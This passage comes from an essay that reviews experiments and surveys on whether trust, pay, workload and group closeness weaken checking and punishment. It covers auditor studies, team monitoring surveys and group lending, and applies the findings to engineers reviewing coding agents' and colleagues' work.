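Bartling and colleagues attribute this to the mix of workers. Some repay a generous wage with effort and others never do, so an employer profits from generosity only if she can find and keep the workers who repay it. Under weak enforcement, employers kept their wage promises in fewer than one deal in seven, and workers soon stopped responding to the promises. Under medium enforcement, some workers repaid high wages, but employers could not identify them again in the next period. High wages lost money on average, and trusting employers gradually lowered the wages they paid.

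Under strong enforcement, trusting employers could test workers and remember the results. They paid an average of 41 points to new workers and 50 to workers they sought out again. After a poor result, they were 28 percentage points less likely to make that worker another personal offer. They had chosen their workers well by the time they paid more than 50, and workers responded to 88% of those wages with an effort of 6 or more.

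Distrustful employers started by offering an average wage of 13. At wages that low, almost every worker gave little effort, so employers saw nothing to change their minds. The payoffs also gave them little reason to try higher wages. The work is worth 10 + 9*e* points on average, where *e* is effort, so a wage of 13 that draws an effort of 2 earns the employer 15 points. At a wage of 41, the employer needs an effort of just over 5 to earn as much in that period, and a distrustful employer does not expect workers to give that much.

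The paper describes the mechanism as equilibrium selection. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing only their own part. In the paper's simplified model, weak and medium enforcement each allow one equilibrium, with low wages and low effort. Strong enforcement allows two. Employers pay well and learn whom to keep in one, and pay badly and learn nothing in the other. Employers' initial beliefs determine which one the market reaches, and the results then confirm those beliefs. The researchers built the model after seeing the data, so the experiment does not test it independently.

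An engineer's use of coding agents could follow the same pattern. If she distrusts them so much that she gives them only spelling fixes, she can't learn from their clean results how they handle harder work. With a little more trust, she might assign a moderately difficult task, read the result closely and decide what to assign next.

The trusting employers used their records more than the distrustful ones did, which is good evidence that trust supports checking. But every employer received her own results automatically and for free, so the experiment cannot show whether trusting employers would have looked less often if looking had taken an hour each time, when trust would be expected to replace checking.

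Another treatment in the same experiment suggests that access to information can substitute for trust. In five markets with distrustful employers and otherwise strong enforcement, every employer could see the results of all the workers in the market. Workers knew that any employer might withhold offers after a poor result. Effort rose to about the level that trusting employers had obtained under strong enforcement.

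### Why the auditor's fee may matter more

Much of the support for the view that pay matters more than trust comes from research on auditors. A company usually hires and pays the firm that audits its accounts, so an auditor who reports a problem risks losing a client. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), Don Moore, Philip Tetlock, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman argue that this conflict influences auditors gradually and largely unconsciously, a process they call moral seduction, and that auditors rarely sell a false opinion deliberately.

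Suppose a client values its unsold stock slightly too high. The rules leave room for judgement, and the auditor finds the client's arguments more convincing than she would if her firm had nothing to lose. She approves the figure and believes she has been fair. The following year, the client overvalues its stock slightly more. Objecting is now harder, because it would suggest she was wrong the year before. After several years, she may accept accounts she would have rejected at the start, without ever deciding to be dishonest.

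On this account, threatening to punish auditors for fraud does little, because they do not think they are committing any. Changing who hires and pays them is more promising.

The account also makes the effect of trust harder to measure. The auditor may sincerely say that she trusts her client, but if the fee made her want to think well of the client, her trust comes partly from the fee. A researcher who found that trusting auditors were more lenient might then mistake an effect of pay for an effect of trust.

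### The experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the companies they audit. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants had to hire auditors, who were supposed to measure the plants' emissions in three seasons each year and report to the state regulator. With the regulator's help, the researchers ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants.

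Under the existing system, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Proper measurement at a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost around 40,000 rupees, so auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, but independent measurements found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, compared with 19% of the independent ones.

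For about half of the plants, chosen at random, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so plants could no longer shop for a lenient one.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges measured a random fifth of the readings again, without warning. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
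- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

At plants under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Emissions also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, according to a survey about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of this fall, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings that were actually within the limit hardly changed. The estimated fall in emissions shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the researchers cap the most extreme readings, although they think those readings were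 genuine.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new system. The change in reporting was therefore not only due to honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

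Too much trust does not easily explain the old system's failure. Before the experiment, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. The regulator gave most reports only a cursory review because it thought they were too inaccurate to use. Its distrust thus led it to check the reports less, which neither view of trust would lead one to expect.

The experiment did not measure trust, so it does not show that trust is unimportant. Random assignment separated plants from auditors they had chosen and might have known for years, so it may have weakened personal ties as well as financial ones. The experiment also cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

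The results better support the combined change in how auditors are hired, paid and checked than any single part of it. Whether they apply to outside evaluators of AI models depends partly on who chooses and pays those evaluators.

### How workload and access can hide the effect of trust

Time limits checking even when nobody has a financial reason to be lenient. Suppose an engineer receives ten changes from an agent each day, each takes an hour to read, and she has four hours for review. She will read four whether she is wary and wants to read nine or trusts the agent more and wants to read five. Her trust affects how many she reads only if it makes her want to read fewer than four.

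An extra two hours would raise the share the wary engineer reads to 60%, but it would not lead a colleague to read more if he already has plenty of time and reads only 10% because he trusts the agent. A study of overloaded reviewers could therefore find that trust makes no difference, while a study of reviewers with spare time finds a large effect, even if both groups think about agents in the same way.

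Lack of access similarly limits checking. If the log leaves out the commands the agent ran, the engineer cannot check them, however suspicious she is and however large her bonus for finding faults. If she gets the full log, her trust can matter, because she has to decide how much of the log to read.

### How to tell the views apart

A review log can show that an engineer didn't open an agent's change, but usually not why. She may have trusted the agent, her manager may have paid her by the number of changes she merged, or she may have had a deadline at noon. Asking her only partly helps, because "I trust the agent" is easier to say than "I was in a hurry".

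The causes also tend to increase together. An auditor who has worked for a client for ten years knows the managers well, depends on the fee and has a routine that leaves little time to look into anything unexpected. Checking can also affect trust, as it did for the senders who came to trust their partners because of what monitoring showed them. A correlation between trust and light checking is therefore compatible with all three views.

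The views do make different predictions about what happens when only one thing changes.

| View | Trust rises, while pay, access and time stay the same | Pay, access or time improves, while trust stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Trust replaces checking | People check less, above all when checks take effort | People may check more, but those with more trust still check less than others in the same position |
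| Trust supports checking | People report more of their own mistakes, accept inspection more readily and make more use of records | Where trust is low, little improves, and effort may fall if people see a new control as a sign of distrust |
| Pay, access and workload matter more | Checking hardly changes | Checking and accuracy improve clearly, even among people who trust each other no more or less than before |

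Counts of reported errors or completed audits are not enough to test these predictions. In Gujarat, some auditors apparently made up their readings, and only the backchecks revealed it.

Even an experiment that varies only trust can mislead if the effect of trust depends on other conditions. Bartling and colleagues found that trust increased effort by about two units on a nine-point scale under strong enforcement but made no difference under weak enforcement. They would have missed this contrast if they had tested only one level of enforcement. A study of agents could have the same problem if it varied how much engineers trusted an agent but gave none of them the time or the logs to check its work.

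## Whether team members who trust each other watch each other less

Two surveys of work teams, published six years apart in the *Academy of Management Journal*, found opposite results. In the first, teams whose members trusted each other more monitored each other less. In the second, they monitored each other more, and the extra monitoring was associated with better work. If the first result applies to an AI developer that relies on engineers to review each other's code, its most trusting team may be the most likely to let a bad change through.

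### Student teams with no supervisor

Claus Langfred's *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2004) covers 71 self-managing teams of MBA students. Members organised the work among themselves and had no supervisor to catch what they missed. They answered separate questions about how much they trusted each other and how much they monitored each other.

The correlation between trust and monitoring was −0.71, which is very strong for a survey of this kind. Differences in trust statistically accounted for about half of the differences in monitoring (0.71² ≈ 0.50). With 71 teams, the 95% interval runs from about −0.57 to −0.81, so chance is a poor explanation.

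Moving from high to very high trust also went with a bigger drop in monitoring than moving from moderate to high. In the earlier example of the engineer and her coding agent, the last few checks mattered far more than the first ones she gave up. If the same is true of colleagues, the most trusting teams were giving up the most important checks.

However, trust was associated with worse performance only where members had high individual autonomy, meaning the freedom to do their own part of the job as they saw fit, so less monitoring did not always go with worse work.

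Suppose four students are writing a report on a struggling airline. If they write it together at one table, each sees what the others are doing without trying to, so they lose little by not monitoring each other. If each writes a section at home, two of them may use different figures for fuel costs. They will notice only if somebody reads the other sections, and on a very trusting team perhaps nobody will.

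A standard way to test for such a pattern is to fit an equation of the form

performance = b₀ + b₁·trust + b₂·autonomy + b₃·(trust × autonomy)

One more unit of trust is then associated with a change in performance of b₁ + b₃·autonomy. When b₃ is negative, trust becomes less helpful as autonomy rises, and at high enough autonomy it is associated with worse performance. Code review at an AI developer is probably towards the high-autonomy end, since engineers often write their changes alone.

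Langfred acknowledged most of the study's limits. He surveyed the teams at a single point in time, so the data cannot show whether trust or reduced monitoring came first. Members might have stopped watching each other because they trusted each other. But if one member kept missing deadlines, his teammates might have started watching him more and trusting him less, which would produce the same negative correlation even if trust had no effect on monitoring.

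The members were students, who can't fire each other and will soon stop working together. Trust in most teams also ranged from moderate to very high, so the study provides little evidence about teams whose members distrust each other. Such a narrow range usually weakens a correlation, which makes −0.71 more striking. The study is also limited because the members themselves reported how much they monitored.

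### Tax consultants who kept working together

In *How does trust affect the performance of ongoing teams?*, De Jong and Elfring (2010) tested whether trust improves the work of tax consultant teams through monitoring, effort, or reflexivity, which is a team's habit of discussing its goals and methods. Their data supported monitoring and effort but not reflexivity.

The part of trust's effect on performance that passes through monitoring is *a* × *b*, where *a* is the effect of trust on monitoring and *b* is the effect of monitoring on performance. Among the tax consultants, more trust went with more monitoring, and more monitoring went with better performance, so *a* and *b* were both positive.

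Langfred's reading of the MBA teams differs only in the sign of *a*, the effect of trust on monitoring. Monitoring still helps, at least where people work separately, but trust reduces it, which hurts performance. The two studies therefore agree that monitoring can be useful but disagree about whether trust increases or reduces it.

Like Langfred's correlation, this kind of model does not establish what causes what. It assumes that trust affects monitoring and that monitoring affects performance, then measures how well the data fit that order. Good results may instead lead the members of a tax team to trust each other and to feel freer to ask each other how the work is going.

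Control could also produce trust. In a study of 41 self-managing healthcare teams, de Jong and his co-authors treated trust as a result of peer control, which they defined as strong team norms combined with pressure from colleagues to follow them. Data from several sources and points in time largely supported their model, although the pattern was more complicated than they had expected. If peer control shapes trust, then a survey that finds trust and monitoring together does not show that trust alone explains the link.

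### What better performance does and doesn't tell us

There is far more evidence on trust and performance than on trust and monitoring. *Trust and team performance* (De Jong, Dirks and Gillespie, 2016) combined 112 studies of 7,763 teams and estimated a correlation of 0.30 between trust within a team and its performance. The relationship remained after accounting for past performance and trust in the team's leader, which makes it less likely that trust merely reflects earlier success.

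The meta-analysis is good evidence that trusting teams tend to do better work, but not that they monitor more, because the outcome it measures is performance. *Trust and performance in business teams* (Morrissette, 2020) also covers performance.

Trust could improve a team's performance and still reduce monitoring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trust raises a performance score by 0.4 because people work harder and share what they know, and lowers it by 0.1 because they miss more of each other's mistakes. A manager who looked only at the total effect of +0.3 would correctly conclude that trust was good for the team, but she wouldn't know that it had also reduced monitoring.

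That hidden loss may be worse for oversight than for ordinary performance. If an engineer on a productive team copies model files to a private laptop and nobody notices, the team's performance rating doesn't fall. It may even rise that quarter because nobody spent time on access reviews. Performance scores reflect mistakes that affect the work, so they would miss some of the breaches a developer most wants to catch.

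The meta-analysis does fit one part of Langfred's result. Trust mattered more for performance where task interdependence was high, meaning that members had to rely on each other to do the work. When people work mostly separately, trust can help less through cooperation, so the harm from weaker monitoring could more easily outweigh the benefits. Low interdependence isn't the same as high individual autonomy, but a team whose members each write a section alone would usually have both.

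### Why the two surveys might disagree

One possible explanation is the age of the team. The tax teams were ongoing, while student teams dissolve at the end of a course or a degree. In *The role of social capital on trust development and dynamics*, Costa, Bijlsma-Frankema and de Jong (2009) followed project teams over time, some with members who already knew each other and some without. A later review, *Trust in work teams* (Costa, Fulmer and Anderson, 2018), reports that higher trust in that study went with less monitoring at the start of a project, but with more monitoring in the middle and at the end.

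A plausible reason for such a reversal is that monitoring and trust can rise together once checking becomes routine. On the first day of a project, nobody knows whether a new colleague is any good, and the people who are most worried check his work most closely. By the third month, the whole team checks work as a matter of course. Those checks have also shown most people that their colleagues are reliable, much as the senders in Schweitzer and colleagues' experiment came to trust partners they had seen behave well.

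But the age of the team can explain Langfred's result only if his MBA teams still counted as early-stage. The two surveys also differ in the kind of work, the members' experience and what they stood to lose, among other things. Comparing one set of students with one set of tax consultants can't separate the effects of these differences. I would put more weight on the longitudinal study, because the change it recorded occurred within the same projects.

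The word "monitoring" may also cover both coordinating with teammates and policing them. A tax consultant who asks whether the payroll figures are ready, because she needs them to finish a return, is coordinating. Policing would be a student checking whether her teammate really read the sources he cites. Both the consultant and the student might agree with a survey statement about keeping an eye on each other's progress. Trust could easily increase coordination, since people who trust each other talk more, and reduce policing.

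Costa and colleagues' review similarly distinguishes monitoring that people expect from monitoring they don't. Flight attendants expect colleagues to watch them, because watching is part of the job and lets one step in when another falls behind. Members of a self-managing team may not expect it and are more likely to take it as a sign of distrust. This is consistent with the earlier example of login changes, where a rule didn't imply distrust of anyone because it applied to everyone.

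The distinction between coordinating and policing seems to me the most useful of these explanations, though neither survey tested it.

It also limits how much reassurance a developer can take from the evidence on tax consultants. An engineer may know that a colleague finished the login change on Tuesday, what it was for and what he is doing next, without having read any of the code.

### When a trust score already contains monitoring

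Some researchers count monitoring as part of trust. In *A Matter of Trust*, Costa (2000) built a measure of trust with four components: a general propensity to trust people, perceived trustworthiness, cooperative behaviour and monitoring behaviour. She expected trust to go with more of the first three and less monitoring. Costa (2003), in *Work team trust and effectiveness*, likewise lists a lack of monitoring among the components of trust. That study covered 395 people in 112 teams at three Dutch social care institutions.

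Counting checks in a measure of trust is defensible if the aim is to describe trusting relationships as a whole, but such a measure cannot be used to test whether trust reduces checking.

Suppose a researcher calculates a trust score by adding up four uncorrelated components with equal variance, one of which is monitoring with its sign reversed. The score will correlate with monitoring at −1/√4, or −0.5. A reader might conclude that trusting teams check less, even though members' beliefs about their colleagues were unrelated to how much they checked. Costa estimated the weight of each component statistically instead of simply adding them up, but her definition creates the same problem.

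This can't fully explain why the two surveys conflict, since Langfred asked about trust and monitoring separately. Still, a reviewer counting the studies that find a negative relationship should first check what went into each trust score.

### What a team's average conceals

Both surveys described each team by its overall levels of trust and monitoring. De Jong and Dirks (2012) argued in *Beyond shared perceptions of trust and monitoring in teams* that differences between members of a team also matter. They called uneven trust "trust asymmetry" and uneven monitoring "monitoring dissensus", and proposed that both change how average trust, average monitoring and performance relate to each other. Two studies supported this, including a cross-lagged panel study, in which researchers measure trust and monitoring more than once and test whether each predicts the other later. Costa and colleagues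 report in their review that average trust improved performance only in teams where trust was fairly even.

Two teams could both average 5 out of 7 on trust, one because every member gives a 5 and the other because half give a 7 and half give a 3. Langfred found that monitoring falls more steeply when trust is high. If that also held for individuals, the uneven team would do less checking. For example, if a member who gives a 3 does 6 checks a week, one who gives a 5 does 5, and one who gives a 7 does 2, the even team averages 5 checks per member and the uneven team averages 4. The uneven team's average is lower because its most trusting members do 3 fewer checks than a member who gives a 5, while its least trusting members do only 1 more.

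Who does the watching matters as well as how much is done. On the team with uneven trust, a few wary people do most of it, and whether they catch a fault depends on whose work they happen to see. An average also leaves out who trusts whom. Eight engineers may have high average trust even though the one person who reviews the login code has good reason to doubt the colleague who writes it, and her doubt matters more for that code than the team's average.

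### The trouble with asking people how much they monitor

A survey records what people think they and their colleagues do, but much checking is invisible to the rest of the team. If an engineer reads a colleague's code change, finds nothing wrong and never mentions it, the others won't include that monitoring in their answers.

People also judge "a lot" of monitoring by what they are used to. A tax consultant whose firm requires a second signature on every return might consider two readings normal and report moderate monitoring. A student who glanced once at a teammate's slides might also report moderate monitoring. Their answers also don't show how well they checked, since someone who skims ten changes may feel she monitors more than someone who reads two carefully.

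Mood can also create a correlation. A contented member may give high marks for trust and, because watching sounds unfriendly, low marks for monitoring. If contentment accounted for a quarter of the variation in each score, it would produce a correlation of −0.25 even if trust and monitoring were otherwise unrelated. To reach Langfred's −0.71, the remaining variation in the two scores would still have to correlate at about −0.61. To produce the −0.71 alone, contentment would have to account for 71% of the variation in both scores, which is hard to believe. Langfred's relationship is therefore probably too strong to be only an effect of mood, although mood may have exaggerated it.

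Records of what people did would avoid some of these problems. A code review system can show who opened a change and how long it stayed open, but not whether anyone was paying attention to it.

### Experiments that count the checks

An experiment could test whether trust reduces checking by raising trust in some teams but not others, then counting how often members check each other. None of the team studies above did this. Bartling and colleagues varied trust in their market experiment, but employers received their results without having to check, so the experiment could not show whether trust reduces checking.

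In *Trust, but verify?*, Goeschl and Jarke (2014) varied the cost of a check and recorded every check that players made. The 152 participants, students in Heidelberg, played in fixed pairs for 12 rounds. In each round, the first player could opt out, which gave both players 15 tokens, or invest. If she invested, her partner could share the proceeds, leaving her with 30 tokens and himself with 25, or take 50 and leave her 5. In a single round, she would therefore expect to earn more by investing if she thought the chance that he would share was above 40%.

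Some pairs learned the result of each round automatically. In other pairs, the first player had to choose whether to look at what her partner had done. Looking was free for some of these players and cost others 5 tokens, a third of what they gained when their partner shared. The partner never found out whether the first player had looked.

| Condition | Share of rounds in which players invested | Share of investments they checked |
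|---|---|---|
| Result shown automatically | 64% | – |
| Checking free | 69% | 100% |
| Checking cost 5 tokens | 71% | 47% |

The differences in investing between the conditions were small enough to be due to chance, and players' stated beliefs about their partners didn't differ reliably either. The fee cut checking by more than half while trust stayed about the same, as one would expect if cost matters more than trust. When checking was free, players checked after all 233 investments, so even people who trusted their partners enough to invest in them wanted to know what had happened.

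Trust does seem to have mattered in the group that had to pay, though. Players who were more confident in their partner were more likely to invest without looking, and players cut back on checking only if they had seen their partner share early on. Most players paid to look in the first round, but after round 5, investing without a check was more common than investing with one. The results suggest that trust helps people decide which checks to skip when they have to pay for them, and that it has little effect when checks are free.

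Some of the decline would have happened even if trust had not grown, because a check is useful only if it changes what a player does later. If a player would otherwise keep investing, catching a persistent cheat in round 1 saves her up to 110 tokens, or 10 in each of the 11 remaining rounds. Catching him in round 11 saves 10, and catching him in round 12 saves nothing, but the fee for checking is always 5. A player whose opinion of her partner never changed would still have good reason to stop checking towards the end, so the experiment cannot show how much of the decline came from trust. Code review doesn't lose its value in this way, because an engineer who finds a fault on her last day can still stop it from being merged.

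The partners noticed that investors were checking less. From the second round on, partners whose investors had to pay to check thought a check less likely than those whose investors could check for free, and many took advantage. Investors who had to pay received 47% of the pair's joint earnings in the first six rounds but only 39% in the last six, compared with about 45% in the last six rounds of the other two conditions. On average, investors had expected little of this strategic behaviour. Total earnings did not fall, since what an investor lost mostly went to her partner. In a workplace, however, the harm from an unchecked fault can easily exceed what the person responsible gains from it.

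The game also lacks most features of a real team. The two players were anonymous, had no shared work to coordinate, and could check without anyone taking offence. It is a fair test of whether a fee discourages checking, but it doesn't show whether an engineer would hesitate to open a friend's code if the friend would see her name in the log.

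## Whether close-knit groups punish breaches less

Langfred found that more trusting teams monitored each other less. Monitoring protects a team only if someone acts on the breaches they see, and members of a close group may be reluctant to act because the person who broke the rule is often a friend.

Suppose the eight engineers from the earlier example now require a second reader for every change to the login code. One Friday night, one of them merges a change without one. On Monday, a teammate notices it in the log. She could ask their manager to suspend his merging rights, raise it at the team meeting, speak to him privately, or do nothing.

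### Why each member leaves it to someone else

Groups have a free-rider problem with rules, because each member would like the others to follow the rule while he skips it. Punishment could solve that problem, but the punisher spends effort and may start a grudge, while everyone benefits from the better behaviour. Each member would therefore also like somebody else to do the punishing, which social scientists call the second-order free-rider problem.

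Suppose a witness would lose 3 points by confronting the offender, and a well-kept rule is worth 1 point to each of the seven teammates who followed it, including her. If she confronted the offender, the team would gain 7 points in total, but she would gain only 1 and lose 3. She does better by staying quiet, and so does each of the other six.

Raising the stakes helps less than one might expect. If the rule is worth 5 to each of them, the witness would rather act than let the breach pass, but she would like it even better if someone else acted. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. Let *n* be the number of witnesses and *q* the chance that any one of them stays out of it. In the equilibrium where all the witnesses are equally likely to act,

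5·qⁿ⁻¹ = 3

The left side is what a witness expects to lose by staying out, which is 5 times the chance that nobody else acts. The right side is what she loses by acting. With two witnesses, *q* is 60%, and the breach goes unpunished 36% of the time. With seven, *q* is about 92%, and the breach goes unpunished 55% of the time.

A group can get around the problem by rewarding members who punish breaches. Thanking them also takes a little effort, so members could in principle leave that to others too, but thanking someone is much easier than confronting someone. In a close-knit group, a witness to a breach has more to lose by upsetting a friend, but also more to gain from the good opinion of the rest of the team.

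### How approval can displace enforcement

In *The Weakness of Strong Ties* (1996), Andreas Flache and Michael Macy simulated a group whose members could reserve approval for colleagues who did their share. The more the members cared about approval, the less well this worked, contrary to what one might expect.

Each round of the simulation has three steps:

1. Every member decides whether to work for the common good and which colleagues to approve of. These choices are partly random.
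2. Every member receives a share of what the group produced and whatever approval the others gave, and bears the cost of any work they did.
3. Members who are satisfied with the result become more likely to repeat what they just did, and dissatisfied members become less likely to.

When two members happen to approve of each other, both are pleased and become more likely to do it again, whether or not either has done any work. Trading approval for work on the common good is harder to learn, because the benefit of one member's work depends on what many others do, while mutual approval depends on only two people. If members at first made every choice by coin toss, two of them would approve of each other in one round out of four, but all eight members of a team would work in the same round only once in 256 rounds.

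In Flache and Macy's model, pairs learn to trade approval before the group learns to enforce its rule. By then, a member who withholds approval from a friend who isn't working risks losing that friend's approval. The model represents cohesion by how much members depend on approval. Greater dependence strengthened the friendships but harmed the common good.

Two engineers who approve each other's code changes with little scrutiny make the same kind of trade. Each gets a quick approval and a pleasant colleague, while the harm from the bugs they let through is spread across the whole company.

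The members of this simulated group learn only by trial and error, whereas people with foresight might see the trap. Flache's 2002 game-theoretical analysis assumed rational members and found that the group could still fail when the task was uncertain, meaning that a bad result might come from bad luck as well as laziness.

An example with invented numbers shows why uncertainty matters. A team agrees to give three weeks of cold treatment to anyone whose work fails. Even careful work fails in one week out of ten, so a careful member loses roughly 0.1 × 3 × A = 0.3A a week under the rule, where A is the value to her of a week of colleagues' approval. Suppose the better work that the rule produces is worth 2 a week to each member. If A is 5, she loses 1.5 and the rule is worth having. If A is 10, she loses 3, and she and her colleagues would do better to stay friends and accept some bad work.

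The example depends on a punishment of fixed length. People who care more about approval might need only an afternoon of coldness to change their ways, and then the harm from mistaken punishments need not grow with closeness. Good evidence would also make mistakes less likely. The engineer's teammates can be certain from the log that he merged his change alone, so they can punish him without worrying that they are punishing him for bad luck. If he had asked for a second reader and she had missed a fault, they couldn't easily tell whether she had been careless or the fault was hard to see.

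### Borrowers in Sierra Leone

Group lending offers real cases in which people must decide whether to punish someone they know. Many lenders to the poor cannot ask for collateral, so they lend to groups whose members are jointly liable. If one member fails to repay, the others have to cover the debt or risk losing future loans. The lender leaves much of the monitoring and sanctioning to the other members, neighbours who know far better than a loan officer whether the borrower's business is doing well.

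In *Able but Unwilling to Enforce* (2020), Nicholas Sabin and Felix Reed-Tsochas studied borrower groups in Sierra Leone. They analyzed records of 1,884 borrowers and 5,487 group repayments, used location data as a proxy for the ties between borrowers, and interviewed 64 borrowers. Greater cohesion improved repayment up to a point, after which it made repayment worse.

They explain this by separating the ability to punish from the willingness to do so. A borrower can punish a defaulter if she knows what he did with the money, sees him often and has something he would miss, such as her companionship or her business as a customer. All of these tend to increase with closeness. But she may be unwilling to punish a friend, or a cousin whose family she will keep seeing.

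If punishment requires both ability and willingness, its strength behaves like the product of the two. Suppose a loose-knit group scores 0.2 for ability and 0.9 for willingness, a moderately close group 0.6 and 0.7, and a very close group 0.9 and 0.2. The products are 0.18, 0.42 and 0.18. The loosest and closest groups punish equally little, but they need different remedies. Better records would help the loose-knit group, whose members don't know what happened, but would do little for the very close group, whose members already know.

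Location is a rough measure of ties, since people who live or work near each other may be strangers or may have fallen out. Repayment is also an indirect measure of punishment. A close group might repay on time without punishing anyone, because friends quietly cover for a member who is short of money. The interviews matter because repayment records alone can't show whether a group pressed a defaulter or paid his debt.

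A single figure for cohesion also leaves out how friendships are arranged. Suppose the eight engineers form two groups of four friends, with no friendships between the groups. They have 12 of the 28 possible friendships, or 43%, and a team with evenly spread friendships could have the same figure. In the divided team, the offender's three friends are close enough to know what he did but may not want to act. The other four might act without much regret but are less likely to hear of it. The split could strengthen or weaken sanctions, depending on whether information passes between the groups. A log that everyone reads would help the divided team more than a team in which everyone is friends.

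### Why other lending studies disagree

Three earlier studies of group lending, all in the *Economic Journal*, reached different conclusions about social ties:

- Bruce Wydick (1999) studied 137 borrowing groups in Guatemala. Social ties by themselves made little difference to repayment, while peer monitoring and members' willingness to put pressure on each other had some benefits.
- Dean Karlan (2007) studied a lender in Peru that formed groups in a nearly random way. Borrowers who lived closer to their fellow members, or were culturally more similar to them, repaid more reliably.
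- Christian Ahlin and Robert Townsend (2007) studied borrowing groups in Thailand. Stronger social ties went with worse repayment, but stronger local sanctions went with better repayment.

Karlan provides the best causal evidence because the groups were nearly random, which largely avoids the problem of self-selection. When borrowers choose their own groups, reliable people may choose each other, and a researcher may mistake their reliability for an effect of friendship. Karlan also found that relationships deteriorated after a default, and that members who knew each other's circumstances could tell whom to punish and whom to excuse. A group that forgives a borrower whose shop burned down punishes less, but it may enforce its rules just as well.

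The three results are compatible if closeness helps only up to a point, as it did in Sierra Leone. Groups formed almost at random probably contain many people who barely know each other, so a little more closeness would help them punish breaches. Groups whose members chose to join with neighbours and relatives may already be past the turning point. A sample with both kinds of group could show almost no effect on average. This explanation is speculative, because the studies also differ in country, lender and measure of ties.

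In both Wydick's and Ahlin and Townsend's results, measured pressure or sanctions did more for repayment than ties did. This pattern better fits the difference between ability and willingness. A lender or manager therefore can't tell from a group's closeness whether its members will act against each other.

### When the group rewards the person who punishes

The sociologist Christine Horne has made the strongest experimental case that closeness increases punishment. She studies metanorms, which are norms about whether and how people should enforce other norms. A team has a metanorm in favour of enforcement if its members thank the engineer who raises the unreviewed change, and one against it if they call her a snitch.

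In one series of experiments, a computer-simulated thief stole from participants. The victim could pay to punish the thief or let the theft go. The other group members then decided how many points to give the victim, which let them reward victims who had punished. The researchers also varied the group's cohesion, defined as how much participants depended on each other for their earnings.

Participants who depended on each other more gave bigger rewards to those who punished, and groups with bigger rewards punished more. Horne and Cutlip (2002) found that a higher cost of punishing directly discouraged victims from doing it, but also made the other members reward punishers more, which led to more punishment.

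Horne reports in *Explaining Norm Enforcement* that concern for relationships, rather than the benefits and costs of the punishment, explained why people rewarded punishers. Highly dependent participants rewarded punishment even when the group lost more from it than it gained. On this account, a close team could become too harsh, for instance by humiliating a colleague over a typing error because each member wants to be seen taking the rules seriously.

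In another experiment, four participants could contribute to a common fund and then give each other points, so they could punish a non-contributor by giving him fewer. The stakes were either low or high, with a contribution bringing each member 2 points or 6. Participants also depended on each other to different degrees, since points from others were worth either the same as their own or three times as much. Higher stakes alone did not strengthen sanctions. Sanctions were strongest when the stakes were high and participants also depended heavily on each other.

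The result changed when members wanted different things. Horne found in *Norm Enforcement in Heterogeneous Groups* that isolated minorities in mixed groups enforced the majority's norm without following it, while majorities followed the norm without enforcing it. Punishing others is therefore poor evidence that someone follows the norm. For example, a security-minded newcomer on a team of engineers who all prefer to move fast might join in teasing people who ask for extra reviews, but still ask for them privately.

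Horne's results seem to contradict Flache and Macy's, but the two settings differ in who has ties to whom. In Horne's experiment, nobody was friends with the computerised thief, so punishing the thief put no friendship at risk. The victim's only valuable ties were with bystanders, who could reward her for punishing. In Flache and Macy's simulation, the punisher wants the approval of the person who deserves the sanction. Horne acknowledges the difference and notes that strong ties between an offender and a potential punisher tend to reduce punishment.

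In another of Horne's experiments, some groups had a stronger legal system, paid for by taxes, that made it cheaper for an individual to have an offender punished. Participants used it, but they also supported each other less in punishing offenders and, over time, valued their relationships less. A security team that handles every breach might likewise save engineers from confronting their friends, but also make them less inclined to support a colleague who speaks up about something the team missed.

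### Teams that policed themselves harshly

James Barker's *Tightening the Iron Cage* (1993) describes this kind of strictness at a small electronics manufacturer that replaced its supervisors with self-managing teams. Team members first agreed on general values, such as taking responsibility for getting orders out on time. As newcomers joined, the founding members turned those values into expectations about how everyone should work, and the teams later wrote many of the expectations down as rules.

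The teams were stricter than the supervisors had been. A supervisor might have overlooked a worker who arrived a few minutes late, but teammates did not. The whole team now watched each worker, whereas the supervisor had often been elsewhere. Workers also found the rules harder to resist because they had made them themselves.

Several features of these teams reduced the second-order problem. A late worker made the others' day longer, so each of them gained something from punishing him. Anyone could tell from the clock who was late, so there was little of the uncertainty in Flache's analysis. A written rule also let a worker criticise a friend without seeming to single him out. When experienced members disciplined newcomers, they were punishing the people they had the weakest ties with.

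Barker studied one company and did not compare close teams with looser ones, so the case can't show how much closeness contributed. Shared rules and visible lateness might have made teams strict even if their members didn't much like each other. *Stronger Than the Sum of Its Parts*, the study of 41 healthcare teams mentioned earlier, argues that strong norms and peer pressure each make the other more effective, which is a related reason to look beyond closeness. People may experience pressure as bullying if they haven't agreed on the norm, and they can easily ignore a norm that nobody presses them to follow.

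### Groups that may need less punishment

Close groups might also punish less because their members break fewer rules. Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2022), in *Measuring "Group Cohesion" to Reveal the Power of Social Relationships*, provide some evidence that close groups work better together without any punishment. They recruited groups of four friends and asked each person privately how close they felt to each of the others. Participants showed this by choosing among pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees, and by rating how readily they would use the word "we" to describe themselves and the other person. The group's cohesion was the average of these ratings.

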